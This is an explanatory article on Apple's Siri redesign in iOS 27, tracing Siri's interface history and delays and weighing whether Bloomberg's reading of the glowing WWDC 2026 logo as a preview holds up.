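# The Siri redesign in iOS 27 and the clues to it in Apple's WWDC 2026 artwork

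## Siri and its delayed overhaul before April 2026

Siri is the voice and text assistant that Apple builds into the iPhone and its other devices. On April 19, 2026, Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, reported that the artwork for the company's June developer conference offered "a glimpse of the revamped Siri interface coming in iOS 27", the next version of the iPhone's operating system. According to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Getting Major Siri Redesign With Chat Interface and Dedicated App* (2026), he expected Siri to appear in the Dynamic Island, the black pill near the top of recent iPhone screens, with a prompt reading "Search or Ask" and a glowing cursor. Apple announced the rebuilt assistant on June 8 under the name Siri AI, opened it to developers for testing the same day and promised users a beta later in the year. The forecast was broadly right. iPhone users swipe down from the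 Dynamic Island to start a conversation (Apple, 2026), and a swirling orb that grows out of the island replaces the light that used to run around the edge of the screen (MacRumors, *Siri Uses Pill Shape to Hide the Dynamic Island in iOS 27*, 2026). This doesn't establish whether Apple's designers meant the artwork as a preview.

Apple introduced Siri on October 4, 2011, with the iPhone 4S. Apple (2011) said the assistant could place calls, send messages, set reminders and search the internet, and would understand that a user who asked "Will I need an umbrella this weekend?" wanted a weather forecast. According to O'Reilly's *Speech Recognition—and Siri*, a chapter from an iPhone manual, Siri began as a spin-off from CALO, a US Department of Defense research project, and Apple bought the company behind Siri in 2010.

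Apple presents each year's major version of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, in June at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC). App developers test the new version over the summer, and Apple releases it to everyone in September, around the time new iPhones go on sale. Smaller updates, such as iOS 26.4, follow through the year. Apple numbered the major versions consecutively until 2025, when it began naming each one after the year following its release. Liedtke (2025), in *Apple admits it’s not ready to roll out Siri AI*, likened this to car makers' model years. iOS 26 therefore came straight after iOS 18, in September 2025, and iOS 27 is due in September 2026.

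Spotlight is Apple's built-in search. On an iPhone, the user swipes down on the home screen and types a few letters to find matching apps, contacts, messages and web results. Before iOS 27, Spotlight and Siri were separate ways to ask a question, and people mainly typed into Spotlight and spoke to Siri. Dark mode is a system setting that shows light text on dark backgrounds. Accounts of the new Siri mention it because a coloured glow stands out far more against black than against white.

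The Dynamic Island arrived in 2022 with the iPhone 14 Pro. The phone's front camera and face-recognition sensors sit in holes in the display, and Apple's software blackens the screen around them so that the whole area looks like one solid pill. Because part of the pill is ordinary screen, it can widen for an incoming call, a running timer or a song, then shrink back.

### How an active Siri looked, 2011 to 2025

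In the first version of Siri, a microphone icon showed that the phone was listening. The user held down the Home button until the phone beeped twice, and the icon turned into a level meter that flashed with the user's voice. About a second after the user stopped speaking, a ring around the icon lit up and moved. According to the O'Reilly manual, this meant Siri was connecting to Apple's servers and working on the request. Siri had its own screen, with a background that imitated linen.

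Apple first redesigned Siri in iOS 7, in 2013. It removed the linen texture and made the interface fade in over whatever was on the screen, a change that iMore's *iOS 7 preview* attributed to the layers and blurs of the system's new style. A moving sound wave replaced the level meter. The Christian Science Monitor's *10 essential iOS 7 tips and tricks* noted that the wave rippled with ambient sound, so users could see that the microphone was live before they spoke.

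Siri filled the screen until iOS 14, in 2020, when Apple reduced it to a small animated blob near the bottom. According to MacStories, the blob pulsed and changed shape as the user spoke, then showed a loading animation while Siri processed the request. Answers also became smaller. A question about the weather brought up a long card with a full forecast in iOS 13, but only a banner with the current conditions and the day's high and low in iOS 14. Apple said at the time that a compact Siri would let people stay in the context of what they were doing.

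In June 2024, Apple announced Siri's next design for iOS 18, "an elegant glowing light that wraps around the edge of the screen" whenever Siri is active (Apple, 2024). The app in use stayed visible in the middle. Apple also let users type to Siri and switch between typing and speaking, which made a microphone or a sound wave a less obvious symbol for it. The light showed users that Siri was on, but Siri no longer had a single spot on the screen, as it had with the icon and the blob. iOS 26 introduced a translucent style called Liquid Glass across the system and kept the edge glow.

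### Two years of delay

The glow reached iPhones well before the more personal Siri that Apple had announced alongside it. Apple presented this Siri at WWDC on June 10, 2024, together with Apple Intelligence, its brand for generative AI features. The new Siri would draw on the user's messages, emails and files, and carry out hundreds of new actions inside apps. It would also understand what was on the screen, so that someone who received a friend's new address in a text could say "Add this address to his contact card". Apple's best-known example was the question "When is Mom's flight landing?", which Siri would answer by finding the flight details on the phone and checking them against live flight data. In the conference demonstration, Siri also retrieved a lunch reservation using information from the Mail and Messages apps, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27's Siri App and 'Search or Ask' Feature*,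 published two years later.

Apple advertised these abilities heavily when it launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024. In March 2025 it postponed them and withdrew the advertisements, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Apple-Siri-Settlement-May-2026* (2026). It is less certain how far along the work had been, but iDrop News' *Siri’s Next Act*, drawing on Gurman's reporting, described it as little more than a barely functioning prototype at the time of the 2024 conference.

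At the next WWDC, on June 9, 2025, Apple said very little about Siri. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said near the start that "This work needed more time to reach our high-quality bar", and the company indicated that the upgrade would not arrive before 2026. The keynote then moved on, mainly to Liquid Glass. Liedtke, reporting for the Associated Press, quoted Forrester analyst Dipanjan Chatterjee as saying that "The silence surrounding Siri was deafening".

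Meanwhile, Apple was looking for better models from other companies. Engadget's *Apple's Siri AI will be powered by Gemini* (2026) cited press reports that named OpenAI and Anthropic as candidates in June 2025 and Google two months later. By November, Apple was expected to run a custom version of Google's Gemini on its own servers. The two companies confirmed an agreement on January 12, 2026. In a joint statement published by Google (2026), they described a multi-year collaboration in which the next generation of Apple's own models would be based on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology, and they promised a more personalised Siri within the year. They did not disclose the terms, but Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) repeated an earlier Bloomberg figure of about $1 billion a year. The companies' statement did not describe how Siri would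 look.

Even with the agreement in place, the date slipped again. Apple had planned to ship the personal features in iOS 26.4, in March 2026. On February 11, Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) reported that testing had run into problems and that Apple might hold some of the features for iOS 26.5 in May or iOS 27 in September. On March 9, Bloomberg Law's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) reported that Apple had also put off a home display, first scheduled for spring 2025, because it depended on the new Siri. When iOS 26.4 came out on March 24, the features were missing, and Thurrott's *Apple to Unveil the New Siri at WWDC 2026 in June* (2026) admitted to having lost track of the delays.

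On May 5, 2026, a few weeks after Gurman's report on the artwork, a filing in a federal court in California showed that Apple would pay $250 million to settle *Landsheft v. Apple*, a consumer class action over its promotion of the missing features. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Agrees to $250 Million Deal Ending AI Feature False Ad Row* (2026) put payments at $25 to $95 per device. The Next Web counted roughly 36 million eligible devices, iPhone 16 and iPhone 15 Pro models that Americans had bought between June 10, 2024 and March 29, 2025. Paying $25 for each of them would cost $900 million, so the range can hold only if most owners never file a claim. Apple admitted no wrongdoing, as Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities* (2026) noted. In a statement that LegalReader reproduced, Apple said the dispute was about "the availability of two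 additional features" beyond the dozens it had delivered.

### What Bloomberg had reported by early April 2026

Most of what the public knew about the new Siri before June 2026 came from Gurman, who reports for Bloomberg and writes Power On, its weekly Apple newsletter, where the report on the artwork appeared. Most of his sources are unnamed people inside or close to Apple, so readers have to judge him by his record. His record on Siri was good. iDrop News credited him with predicting that the personal features would miss iOS 18.4 long before Apple conceded it, and with breaking the news that Apple wanted Google as a partner, though it granted that he "doesn't get everything right".

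An early sign of a chatbot came on September 26, 2025, when Bloomberg reported that Apple's AI division had built an iPhone app resembling ChatGPT, code-named Veritas, to test new Siri functions such as searching a user's emails and songs or editing photos. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Builds a ChatGPT-Like App to Help Test the Revamped Siri* (2025) describes it as a tool for Apple's own staff.

On January 21, 2026, Gurman reported that Apple would turn Siri into a chatbot, code-named Campos, and build it into the iPhone, iPad and Mac. People would still call it up by voice or with the side button, but it would "replace the current Siri interface", according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Revamp Siri as Built-In Chatbot to Fend Off OpenAI* (2026). In a longer quotation in Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* (2026), he said the personal features would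 arrive first, in iOS 26.4 and inside the existing interface, with the chatbot later in the year. Under that plan, the features from 2024 would have appeared in the spring with the old edge glow. Because of the February snags, they moved to iOS 27 along with the redesign, and Apple would have to show both at WWDC in June.

Gurman's most detailed account of the design appeared on March 24, the day after Apple announced the conference dates. It described a separate Siri app for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, which would look much like a thread in Messages, with chat bubbles, a list or grid of past conversations, and a way to upload documents and photos. iClarified's *Apple to Launch Standalone Siri App and Chatbot Experience in iOS 27* (2026) reported that Federighi had long resisted a chat interface, but the popularity of ChatGPT forced the change. By then the code name was appearing without its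 last letter, as "Campo". Some outlets used it for the new Siri as a whole, and others, including AppleInsider, used it for the app.

The app was a reversal from January, when Gurman wrote that Apple was testing one internally but had no plans to offer it to customers. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Overhaul* (2026) took the charitable view that plans had changed, and one of the site's readers replied that the likelier explanation was "Gurman was wrong. Again." Outsiders couldn't tell which was true. The January story had mentioned the internal app, which makes a change of plan easy to believe, but a reporter who writes about plans can explain nearly any mistaken report by saying that the plans changed. Apple's June announcement did include a Siri app, as the later report had said.

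The March 24 report also linked Siri to Spotlight, but outlets described the change differently. AppleInsider described a deeper integration of Siri into the existing search, while MacRumors and iClarified said Siri would replace Spotlight. According to iClarified, a single interface would search both the device and the web, and show summaries, bullet points and images directly in the results. A prompt that offers both to search and to ask makes sense for a merged tool, but would have been odd for the old Siri.

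On March 26, Bloomberg reported that Siri would open to rival AI assistants in iOS 27, having previously worked only with ChatGPT. The story, published by Bloomberg Law as *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026), presented the change as part of an attempt to turn around Apple's fortunes in AI. On March 29, Power On gave the feature's name as "Extensions", according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Rumored to Feature All-New Siri App With 'Extensions' Feature* (2026). On April 1, Christoffel (2026) wrote in *iOS 27’s new Siri is coming* that the changes sounded "very much worth the wait".

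The part of the March 24 report that matters most for the later argument about the artwork describes how Siri would appear on the screen. *Apple purportedly plans a standalone Siri app for iOS 27* (Sellers, 2026) quoted it from Bloomberg. One design in testing would put Siri inside the Dynamic Island at the top of the screen, with the prompt "Search or Ask". While Siri worked on a request, a pill-shaped label reading "Searching" would appear next to a glowing Siri icon. The results would then open in a larger translucent panel, which the user could pull down to continue the conversation. iClarified added that this design would replace the glowing screen edges of iOS 18.

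Gurman said only that Apple was testing this design, and Apple drops many designs it tests. But he had reported the Dynamic Island, the prompt and a glowing icon 26 days before he wrote about the artwork on April 19. He and anyone who had read him in March therefore already knew what the new Siri was supposed to look like when they saw the artwork.

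## What Apple's event artwork had revealed before 2026

Many who retold Gurman's report in April 2026 assumed that Apple hides product clues in its promotional images. PhoneArena (2026) wrote that the company's "track record speaks volumes" and gave three examples: "Hi, Speed" for 5G iPhones, "Far Out" for satellite connectivity, and the 2025 conference logo for Liquid Glass. Kamil (2026), in *WWDC 2026 Logo Apparently Hints At A New Look For Siri*, likewise said that Apple had typically used its WWDC posters this way. These lists leave out wrong guesses and don't mention how much people already knew when they guessed right.

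Apple usually sends invitations about a week before an event, with a picture and a short tagline. Journalists have long tried to guess new products from them, which Fortune (2013) called "a parlor game". Some of the early clues were obvious. AppleInsider's *'Loaded' expectations*, a sceptical piece from April 2021, cites the tagline "Hint: It's not a Mac" for the first iPod in 2001 and a 2010 picture of a lion behind the Apple logo, which gave away the name of Mac OS X Lion.

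### "Hi, Speed" and "Far Out"

On October 6, 2020, Apple announced an online event with the words "Hi, Speed" and a dark blue picture of orange and blue rings around its logo. 9to5Mac's *Apple's 'Hi, Speed' iPhone 12 invite sparks speculation* collected guesses about what the invitation meant. The words seemed to refer to 5G, the faster mobile network standard, and to Apple's A14 chip. The rings reminded people of Apple's round AirTag trackers, of sound waves from a small HomePod speaker or over-ear headphones, and even of Siri. A week later Apple announced the HomePod mini and the iPhone 12 with 5G, but no AirTags or headphones.

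The "Hi, Speed" tagline was a reasonable clue to 5G, but it added very little to what people already knew. On the day of the invitation, Gurman (2020) wrote in *Apple is expected to reveal its new iPhones* that Apple would unveil four iPhones with 5G. He based this on Bloomberg's earlier reporting and didn't mention the artwork. AppleInsider's *Give up analyzing Apple's 'Hi, Speed' invitation for clues* jokingly counted five roughly circular shapes in the artwork as proof of 5G. It argued that the design meant nothing, but still expected a 5G phone.

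The rings in Apple's "Hi, Speed" event artwork turned out to be the iPhone 12's default wallpapers, mixed together and turned on their side, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple's event artwork usually only hints at one thing*. PhoneArena's 2022 article *iPhone 14 event invite's Far Out tagline & spacey theme* said that the tagline had indicated 5G but that the graphic held no clues.

The "Far Out" invitation of August 2022 showed the Apple logo among stars. 9to5Mac's *Does Apple's 'Far out' invite artwork hint at iPhone 14 features?* described satellite connectivity as one of the most obvious possibilities, and also listed a camera mode for the night sky and an always-on display. *Apple Hints at Astrophotography in September 7 'Far Out' Event* (2022), from the photography site PetaPixel, favored the camera explanation. On September 7 Apple announced emergency messaging by satellite for the iPhone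 14. By the next day, *Elon Musk says SpaceX has had 'promising conversations' with Apple* (Grush and Gurman, 2022) had reported on possible partners for the service.

Here too, the people who guessed right could draw on earlier reports. 9to5Mac had reported in March that Apple was working on satellite features, and Bloomberg had described two of them. Fierce Network's *Rumors mount ahead of Apple's 'Far out' iPhone 14 event* added that the satellite company Globalstar had agreed in February to buy 17 satellites to serve an unnamed customer. The stars may have helped people choose among the rumours, but they suited too many of them, including the always-on display, which also arrived, on the iPhone 14 Pro. PhoneArena had offered what it called "a bad take", that the mostly black image with its faint logo stood for the new phones' camera cutouts, which could generously be read as a prediction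 of the Dynamic Island. Gurman himself suggested, according to Cupertino Lens' *Apple's Love Letter to the Cosmos* (2022), that "Far Out" referred to how early Apple had sent the invitations.

### The conference artwork of 2024 and 2025

WWDC is mostly about software, so its artwork could show what a new interface will look like. The artwork of 2024 and 2025 is the best evidence that it sometimes does. In April 2021, 9to5Mac had considered looking for such clues a waste of time, since WWDC graphics "almost never include hints".

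Apple announced the 2024 conference on March 26 with a "WWDC24" logo on a black background. In *Is Apple's WWDC 2024 Invite Hiding Any Easter Eggs?* (2024), BGR identified Siri's colours in the logo as one possible clue and joked that the black might mean a night mode for iOS. Two years later, people seriously made much the same point about dark mode. In *Apple just dropped another hint at iOS 18's massive Siri upgrade* (2024), iMore noticed Siri's colours moving around the Apple logo on the developer site and expected a major overhaul. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, posted that the event would be "Absolutely Incredible!", and AppleInsider took the capital letters to mean AI in *Greg Joswiak has given a not-so subtle hint* (2024). On June 10 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, including what Smith (2024) called "a major boost to Siri" in *The biggest announcements from Apple's most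 important event of the year*.

These guesses were right about the subject, which the press had been reporting on for months, but they did not anticipate the design. BGR and iMore matched the artwork to Siri's existing colours, and neither predicted a light around the edge of the screen. The glow in the 2024 logo seems to have been recognised as a clue to Siri's new look only later. Gotechtor's *Apple's WWDC Logo Has a Hidden Detail* (2026) reported that Bloomberg now described the logo's glowing design as a hint toward Siri in Apple Intelligence.

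The 2025 artwork revealed more. Apple announced that year's conference on March 25 with a logo whose "25" looked like frosted glass. Apple's caption called the image only "text-based artwork" (Apple, 2025). The same day, MacRumors' *WWDC 2025 Logo Hints at iOS 19's New Design* (2025) linked the numerals to visionOS, the Vision Pro headset's software, and to a rumoured iPhone redesign full of translucent buttons and menus. John (2025), in *The WWDC 2025 logo gives me hope*, read the glass the same way, but also hoped that the splash of colour on the letters "WWDC" meant a more colourful iOS.

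On June 2, 2025, a week before the WWDC keynote, Apple replaced its first tagline, "On the horizon", with "Sleek peek", and its glass-like rainbow graphic with a glass-like Apple logo (MacRumors, *Apple Shares New 'Sleek Peek' Teaser Ahead of WWDC 2025 Next Week*, 2025). Miller (2025) thought the new tagline referred more clearly to the redesign (*Apple teases iOS 26 redesign with new 'Sleek peek' WWDC tagline*). On June 9 Apple announced Liquid Glass, with buttons, menus and panels that look like see-through glass. Jackson (2025) observed that rumours had already detailed it (*Apple Unveils Liquid Glass OS Design at WWDC 2025*).

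This is about the best prediction on record. People named the right feature eleven weeks ahead from a visible property of the image, and the later teasers fitted the same reading. But they also drew on earlier rumours. MacRumors cited Gurman's reports from earlier that March and a January video in which the leaker Jon Prosser showed a mock-up of a more translucent Camera app. AppleInsider (2025) gave the same order of events, with rumours in early March and the logo in late March. One MacRumors reader, judging only by appearance, thought the "25" resembled "a broken neon lamp".

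Two good years in a row are weak evidence that Apple had changed its practice. If it had, the older failures would be a poor guide to 2026.

### Guesses that failed

The artwork for WWDC 2021 led many people on Twitter to predict augmented-reality glasses, which would lay digital images over the wearer's view, but Apple announced none. The artwork showed Memoji, Apple's cartoon avatars, peering at an opening MacBook, with the screen reflected in their glasses. Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC 2021* (2021) quoted several of these people and replied that a reflection of the laptop's own apps was far more likely. Gruber (2021), who writes the Apple site Daring Fireball, thought an announcement was possible but advised against reading too much into the artwork. He added that Apple must have known people would, so it was "at the very least" a deliberate tease.

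In May 2021, two weeks before WWDC, Apple released another image, in which a pair of glasses reflected the computer codes for the knife and fork, sleeping face and laptop emoji. Cult of Mac's *Clue in WWDC image might mean new MacBook Pro coming soon* (2021) reported that some people hoped for a new Mac, and that Prosser had written "i can confirm macbook pro is coming." 9to5Mac's *Roundup* (2021) recorded that it didn't appear at the conference. Cupertino Lens later interpreted the emoji as a joke about sleepless developers who eat in front of their Macs.

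In an earlier case, Apple's invitation for September 2015 read "Hey Siri, give us a hint", and Rugg, in *Your Guide to Apple's "Hey Siri" Event Wednesday*, thought it "only fair" to expect a smarter Siri from an event with such a name. Apple announced more modest changes. The iPhone 6s could listen for "Hey Siri" on battery power, and the new Apple TV took Siri commands. AppleInsider counted this as a failed guess because people had speculated about a major overhaul, though it could generously be called half right.

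The same AppleInsider piece described two more failed predictions. In January 2010, the *Los Angeles Times* and other outlets reported a theory that splashes of paint on an invitation meant a tablet called the "Apple Canvas", but Apple named it the iPad. In September 2020, iPhone users could view the "Time flies" logo in augmented reality, and CNET suggested that Apple might unveil a headset. The event was mainly about the Apple Watch, which the word "time" might have suggested.

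### Clues that people found afterwards

*Apple's iPhone Event Invites* (Birchler, 2019) lists the invitation, the guesses at the time and the products for each iPhone event from 2011 to 2019. Birchler counted two invitations as completely obvious, three with clues that people guessed, two with tenuous clues that nobody guessed, and two with no real clue. One of the obvious ones, from 2011, revealed only the event's date, time and place, so four of the nine had a product clue that people read correctly in advance. The best of these may be from 2016, when people guessed that the second camera on the iPhone 7 Plus would blur the background of photos.

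Even this count depends on who judges the clues. Birchler counted the coloured 2019 logo as a probable clue to the iPhone 11's colours, although the shades were noticeably different and there was no blue iPhone 11. PhoneArena later wrote that the logo had the same colours as the phones, while 9to5Mac said it depicted the style of the default wallpapers. Birchler took the 2013 tagline, "This should brighten everybody's day", as a hint at the colourful iPhone 5C, but Fortune thought it had signalled nothing about the new phones. Fortune did report that Kastrenakes of The Verge, after seeing the iPhone 5S, noticed the shape of its home button in the picture.

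Resemblances are much easier to find after an event, because people know which product to look for and can ignore any part of the image that doesn't fit. 9to5Mac matched Apple's wallpapers to the artwork for all three of its autumn events in 2020 and for the iPhone events of 2017 and 2019. These resemblances are real, but a company that reuses its own colours and shapes will produce them even if nobody there means to leave a clue.

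### How much a glow is worth

Apple often uses glowing logos. The 2017 iPhone X invitation had a soft glow that matched a wallpaper. Neon lights on the 2021 "California Streaming" invitation led to guesses about a bronze iPhone and night-sky photography, but Cupertino Lens concluded that the lights meant almost nothing. In August 2024 Apple sent out a neon logo with the words "It's Glowtime", which Axios (2024) said "offered little hint". 9to5Mac's *iPhone 16 'It's Glowtime' event hints at major Apple Intelligence focus* connected the logo with Siri's edge glow, which is very plausible, but Apple had already shown that design in June. TechRadar's *Apple just sent out invites for the iPhone 16 event* also suggested Siri, followed by a new phone colour, brighter screens and better photos in low light.

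A year later, Apple promoted its "Awe dropping" event with a logo that it said "radiates", as quoted in BGR's *Apple's iPhone 17 Event Invite Hints At Possible New Features And Products*. Fortune (2025) linked the logo's heat-map colours to the orange and blue finishes and the cooling system that leakers expected on the iPhone 17 Pro. The phone had all of these, and none related to Siri. Including the WWDC 2024 logo, that makes five glowing images, only one of which came before a new look for Siri. This isn't a complete survey, but it shows how difficult it is to predict a Siri redesign from glowing artwork.

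What matters is how much more often a motif appears when the product follows than when it doesn't. Bayes' rule puts this as a multiplication of odds:

odds after seeing the glow = odds before × (chance of a glow if a new Siri look follows ÷ chance of a glow if none does)

Suppose, using invented numbers rather than Apple's record, that 20 of 100 conferences bring a new look for Siri. If the artwork has a glow for 80% of those 20 conferences (16) and 40% of the other 80 (32), then 48 conferences have a glow, and 16 of them bring a new look. Seeing a glow therefore raises the probability of a new look from 20% to 33%, which is still less likely than not.

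| Illustrative case | Probability before | Motif appears if a new Siri look follows | Motif appears if none does | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glow, no inside information | 20% | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| A rare motif, no inside information | 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| A glow, plus a credible inside report | 80% | 80% | 40% | 89% |

The second row is closer to the glassy "25", assuming Apple seldom draws numerals that way. A motif that rarely appears without the product is a much stronger clue than one Apple uses every year or so.

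The third row supports the obvious defense of Gurman. He had already described the Siri design that Apple was testing, so in 2026 he began with a high probability and a specific design to compare with the artwork. For a reader in that position, the glow is a small confirmation, and it is reasonable to end up confident. But nearly all of that confidence comes from the report, and it would have been almost as strong if Apple had drawn its logo in plain white. The report is also only as reliable as its source. Prosser claimed inside knowledge in 2021 too, and the MacBook Pro he "confirmed" wasn't at WWDC.

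A reporter with inside knowledge of the new Siri can say that the artwork resembles it, but that knowledge is less helpful for judging whether Apple intended the resemblance. The artwork could be a deliberate preview, or Apple could simply have used the same visual style twice, as may have happened with the wallpaper matches. To tell which, the reporter would need to hear from someone who worked on the artwork.

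## The March artwork and Bloomberg's report of April 19, 2026

Apple published the first WWDC26 artwork on March 23, 2026, in the press release announcing the conference dates. It shows "WWDC26" on a black background, with bright light from the "26" spilling over the edges of the numerals. The picture description in Six Colors' *Apple sets WWDC 26 for week of June 8* (2026) garbles the text and describes a glowing letter C instead of the number, but it also mentions a "rainbow halo". Apple's (2026) caption was as bland as the previous year's: "Artwork representing Apple's 2026 Worldwide Developers Conference."

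*The Harsh Glare in the Apple WWDC 26 Logo* (2026), apparently a Gizmodo article copied on diyhaven858.wasmer.app, described the light as harsh and overexposed and compared it to halation, a flaw of film photography. In halation, some of the light from a very bright object passes through the film, bounces off the back and exposes the film again, leaving a coloured fringe around the object. Some people buy expensive iPhone apps to imitate the effect, so a designer could have drawn the numerals this way just because the look was in fashion.

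Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, posted an animated version of the artwork when Apple announced the WWDC dates, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple has already teased Siri’s new design coming in iOS 27* (2026). The blogger kalebcadle wrote in *WWDC26 Has Been Announced!* (2026) that the "26" in Apple's teaser video flickers as it goes from dim to bright.

Apple also used this kind of light on things other than the "26". Basic Apple Guy's *WWDC26* (2026) described a dark conference page with a "softly, almost fuzzily illuminated" view of Apple Park, the company's ring-shaped headquarters. The Gizmodo copy described the same glow around two white concentric rings in an image advertising the in-person event at Apple Park. This makes it harder to treat the lit "26" as a picture of one particular part of Siri. If Apple took the glow from Siri, it used it as a style for the whole campaign.

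### Readings of the artwork before April 19

On announcement day, people paid more attention to Apple's words than to the artwork. The press release promised "incredible updates for Apple platforms, including AI advancements". Christoffel (2026), in *Apple teases ‘AI advancements’ to be unveiled at WWDC this year*, noted that Apple rarely gives specifics before the conference, and thought the phrase was intentional in a year when the company badly needed to deliver on AI. According to Macworld's *Apple announces AI-fueled WWDC26 to kick off June 8* (2026), Apple had never before used the term "AI" in a WWDC announcement.

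MacRumors' *WWDC 2026 to Showcase Apple's 'AI Advancements'* (2026) took the wording as a hint at new Siri features, a fairly safe conclusion after the promise Apple and Google had made in January. Those two words in the press release are better evidence than any logo that WWDC would feature Siri, but they don't indicate what Siri would look like. MacRumors illustrated the article with the glowing ring but didn't comment on it, and its main story of the day, *Apple Announces WWDC 2026 Will Take Place June 8 to 12* (2026), didn't interpret the artwork either. Basic Apple Guy wrote of the dark page that "What it means is anyone's guess."

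kalebcadle did make a guess, and it was Spotlight, Apple's built-in search. He thought the "26" glowed like a lightbulb, more obviously so in the video. He also noticed that Apple had written that the conference "will spotlight incredible updates", where "highlight" would have seemed more natural to him. He admitted that he might be "a nerd reading far too much into this".

His guess was closer than his reasoning justified. "Spotlight" is a common verb in press releases, and a lightbulb is a different kind of light from a spotlight. But the next day Bloomberg reported that Apple was working to replace Spotlight with Siri, so the new Siri would take over search. He already knew of the rumours about a Siri chatbot but didn't connect the glow with Siri. A bright number on black can represent a lamp, a spotlight, a cursor or nothing at all, and someone who hasn't seen the product has little basis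 for choosing between them.

Gurman doesn't seem to have connected the artwork with the Siri redesign at first. He described the Dynamic Island design on March 24, a day after the artwork appeared. MacRumors, Sellers and MacDailyNews' *Apple plans standalone Siri app, new ‘Ask Siri’ feature, chatbot-like experience* (2026) mention the Island, the prompt or the end of the edge glow in their accounts of his report, but none compares the design with the artwork. Perhaps he hadn't noticed the resemblance. He may also have learned about the glowing cursor only later, since it first appears in the April report.

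### What Gurman reported

The comparison appeared in Power On on Sunday, April 19, 27 days after the artwork became public, under the headline "Apple's Revamped Siri Interface in iOS 27 Is Hidden in WWDC Teaser". In the central passage, which 9to5Mac quoted at length, Gurman wrote that "Siri's new look is what Apple is highlighting in its teaser." In "the design currently being tested within the company", he reported, Siri sits in the Dynamic Island, which expands when the user triggers Siri and shows the prompt "Search or Ask" with a glowing cursor. He added, "It looks similar to how the '26' is highlighted in the conference's logo."

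The "it" in that last sentence could mean the cursor or the whole expanded Island. MacRumors' *WWDC 2026 Graphic Teases Major iOS 27 Feature* (2026) took it to mean the cursor, while 9to5Mac wrote that the expanded pill glows like the artwork. Either way, the likeness is in the lighting, not the shape, because a text cursor is a thin upright line and "26" is two curved numerals. The video's flicker is arguably closer to a blinking cursor than the still image is, but 9to5Mac mentioned only that the video also had the glow.

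Gurman also reported that a "thin glow", as MacRumors quoted him, would run around the edges of the Island when the user calls up Siri. According to AppleInsider (2026), this glow would match the colours of Siri's animation. Gurman said the search field in the separate Siri app would glow too, and that the effect would be most striking in dark mode. 9to5Mac and PhoneArena (2026) both gave this as the reason for the artwork's black background.

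The table below separates details that required knowledge of the unreleased design from those Gurman could work out from Apple's artwork. The middle column is based on outlets that quoted or summarised his March report.

| Claim on April 19 | Already reported on March 24? | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Siri sits in the Dynamic Island | Yes, as one design in testing | Knowledge of the design |
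| The Island expands when the user triggers Siri | Partly: a larger panel opened for results | Knowledge of the design |
| The prompt reads "Search or Ask" | Yes | Knowledge of the design |
| A glowing cursor stands beside the prompt | No, only a glowing Siri icon | Knowledge of the design |
| A thin glow surrounds the Island and the Siri app's search field | No | Knowledge of the design |
| The effect is strongest in dark mode | No | Knowledge of the design, though it holds for almost any glow |
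| The lit "26" resembles the new Siri | No | Gurman's comparison |
| Apple made the artwork black because of dark mode | No | Inference about Apple's intent |
| Apple is "highlighting" the new Siri | No | Inference about Apple's intent |

The April report's main new details about the design were the cursor and the thin glow. They were useful because they were specific enough that the June announcement could prove them wrong. The remark about dark mode was much less likely to be wrong.

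The quoted passage cites no sources and refers only to a design "currently being tested". According to the Gizmodo copy, Gurman attributed the design to anonymous people with inside knowledge of Apple. MacDailyNews' *Apple's WWDC 2026 teaser hints at a major Siri redesign* (2026) went further, saying that "Sources familiar with the matter" had told Gurman that the glow in the artwork hinted at the new Siri. If so, that would be the most important sentence in the coverage, because someone inside Apple would be vouching that the hint was deliberate.

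It is probably a mistake. Nothing in the passages quoted from Gurman supports it, and other outlets described the comparison as his own work. AppleInsider wrote that he had "seized upon" the logo, and PhoneArena that he "broke down" the promotional materials. He could have had a source in Apple's marketing department and not mentioned it, but he would have had a strong reason to cite that source, at least anonymously, as evidence that Apple intended the resemblance.

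Without one, his case for intent consists of the resemblance, the black background and Apple's habits. Gotechtor reported that Bloomberg also pointed to the 2024 and 2025 logos, the two best precedents he could have chosen for those habits. He certainly meant the claim about intent, which wasn't just a headline writer's flourish. In late May, he recalled having written "that the new Siri interface was hidden in the company's initial promotion", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27’s new Siri design will look like this, per report* (2026).

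The timing weakens this claim a little. On March 24, Gurman called the Dynamic Island version "one new design in testing", which suggests that Apple was also considering others. On April 19, Bloomberg described it as "the design currently being tested". Apple had published the artwork before either report and must have drawn it earlier still. If Apple hadn't yet chosen a design by then, it would have been advertising one that it might not use.

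The artwork could still have been a deliberate preview if all the candidates had the same glow, or if Apple had decided before Gurman heard about it. The change from "one" to "the" may also be loose wording. But Apple would have had to settle at least the lighting of the new Siri by March 23, eleven weeks before the keynote, and no one quoted in the coverage had said it did.

### The warning that the design could change

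Gurman warned that Apple could still alter the interface before June. The outlets that repeated this warning tended to play it down. 9to5Mac thought Apple seemed to be going with this design. AppleInsider doubted that Apple would change it because the company was already subtly marketing it, and PhoneArena wrote that Apple "wouldn't weave design cues into promotional materials unless it planned to ship them".

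This reasoning is circular. The artwork looked like a picture of Siri because Gurman had described the design in testing, and its appearance in the artwork then made the design look final. If the resemblance was accidental, the artwork doesn't show how firmly Apple had decided on the design. Even if Apple intended it, an advertisement is a weaker commitment than PhoneArena supposed. Apple presumably planned to ship the personal Siri features when it advertised them in 2024, but it later delayed them.

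Gurman had described the same Island and the same prompt twice, almost four weeks apart, which was a better reason to expect the design to survive and didn't depend on the artwork. A design still in testing in late April, seven weeks before the keynote, had a decent chance of being shown there.

He also wrote that Siri in iOS 27 would handle several commands in one request, in addition to the chatbot features he had already described. According to AppleInsider, he said the conference's other main focus would be performance, with bug fixes and improvements to speed and battery life, and he expected some features for businesses and schools.

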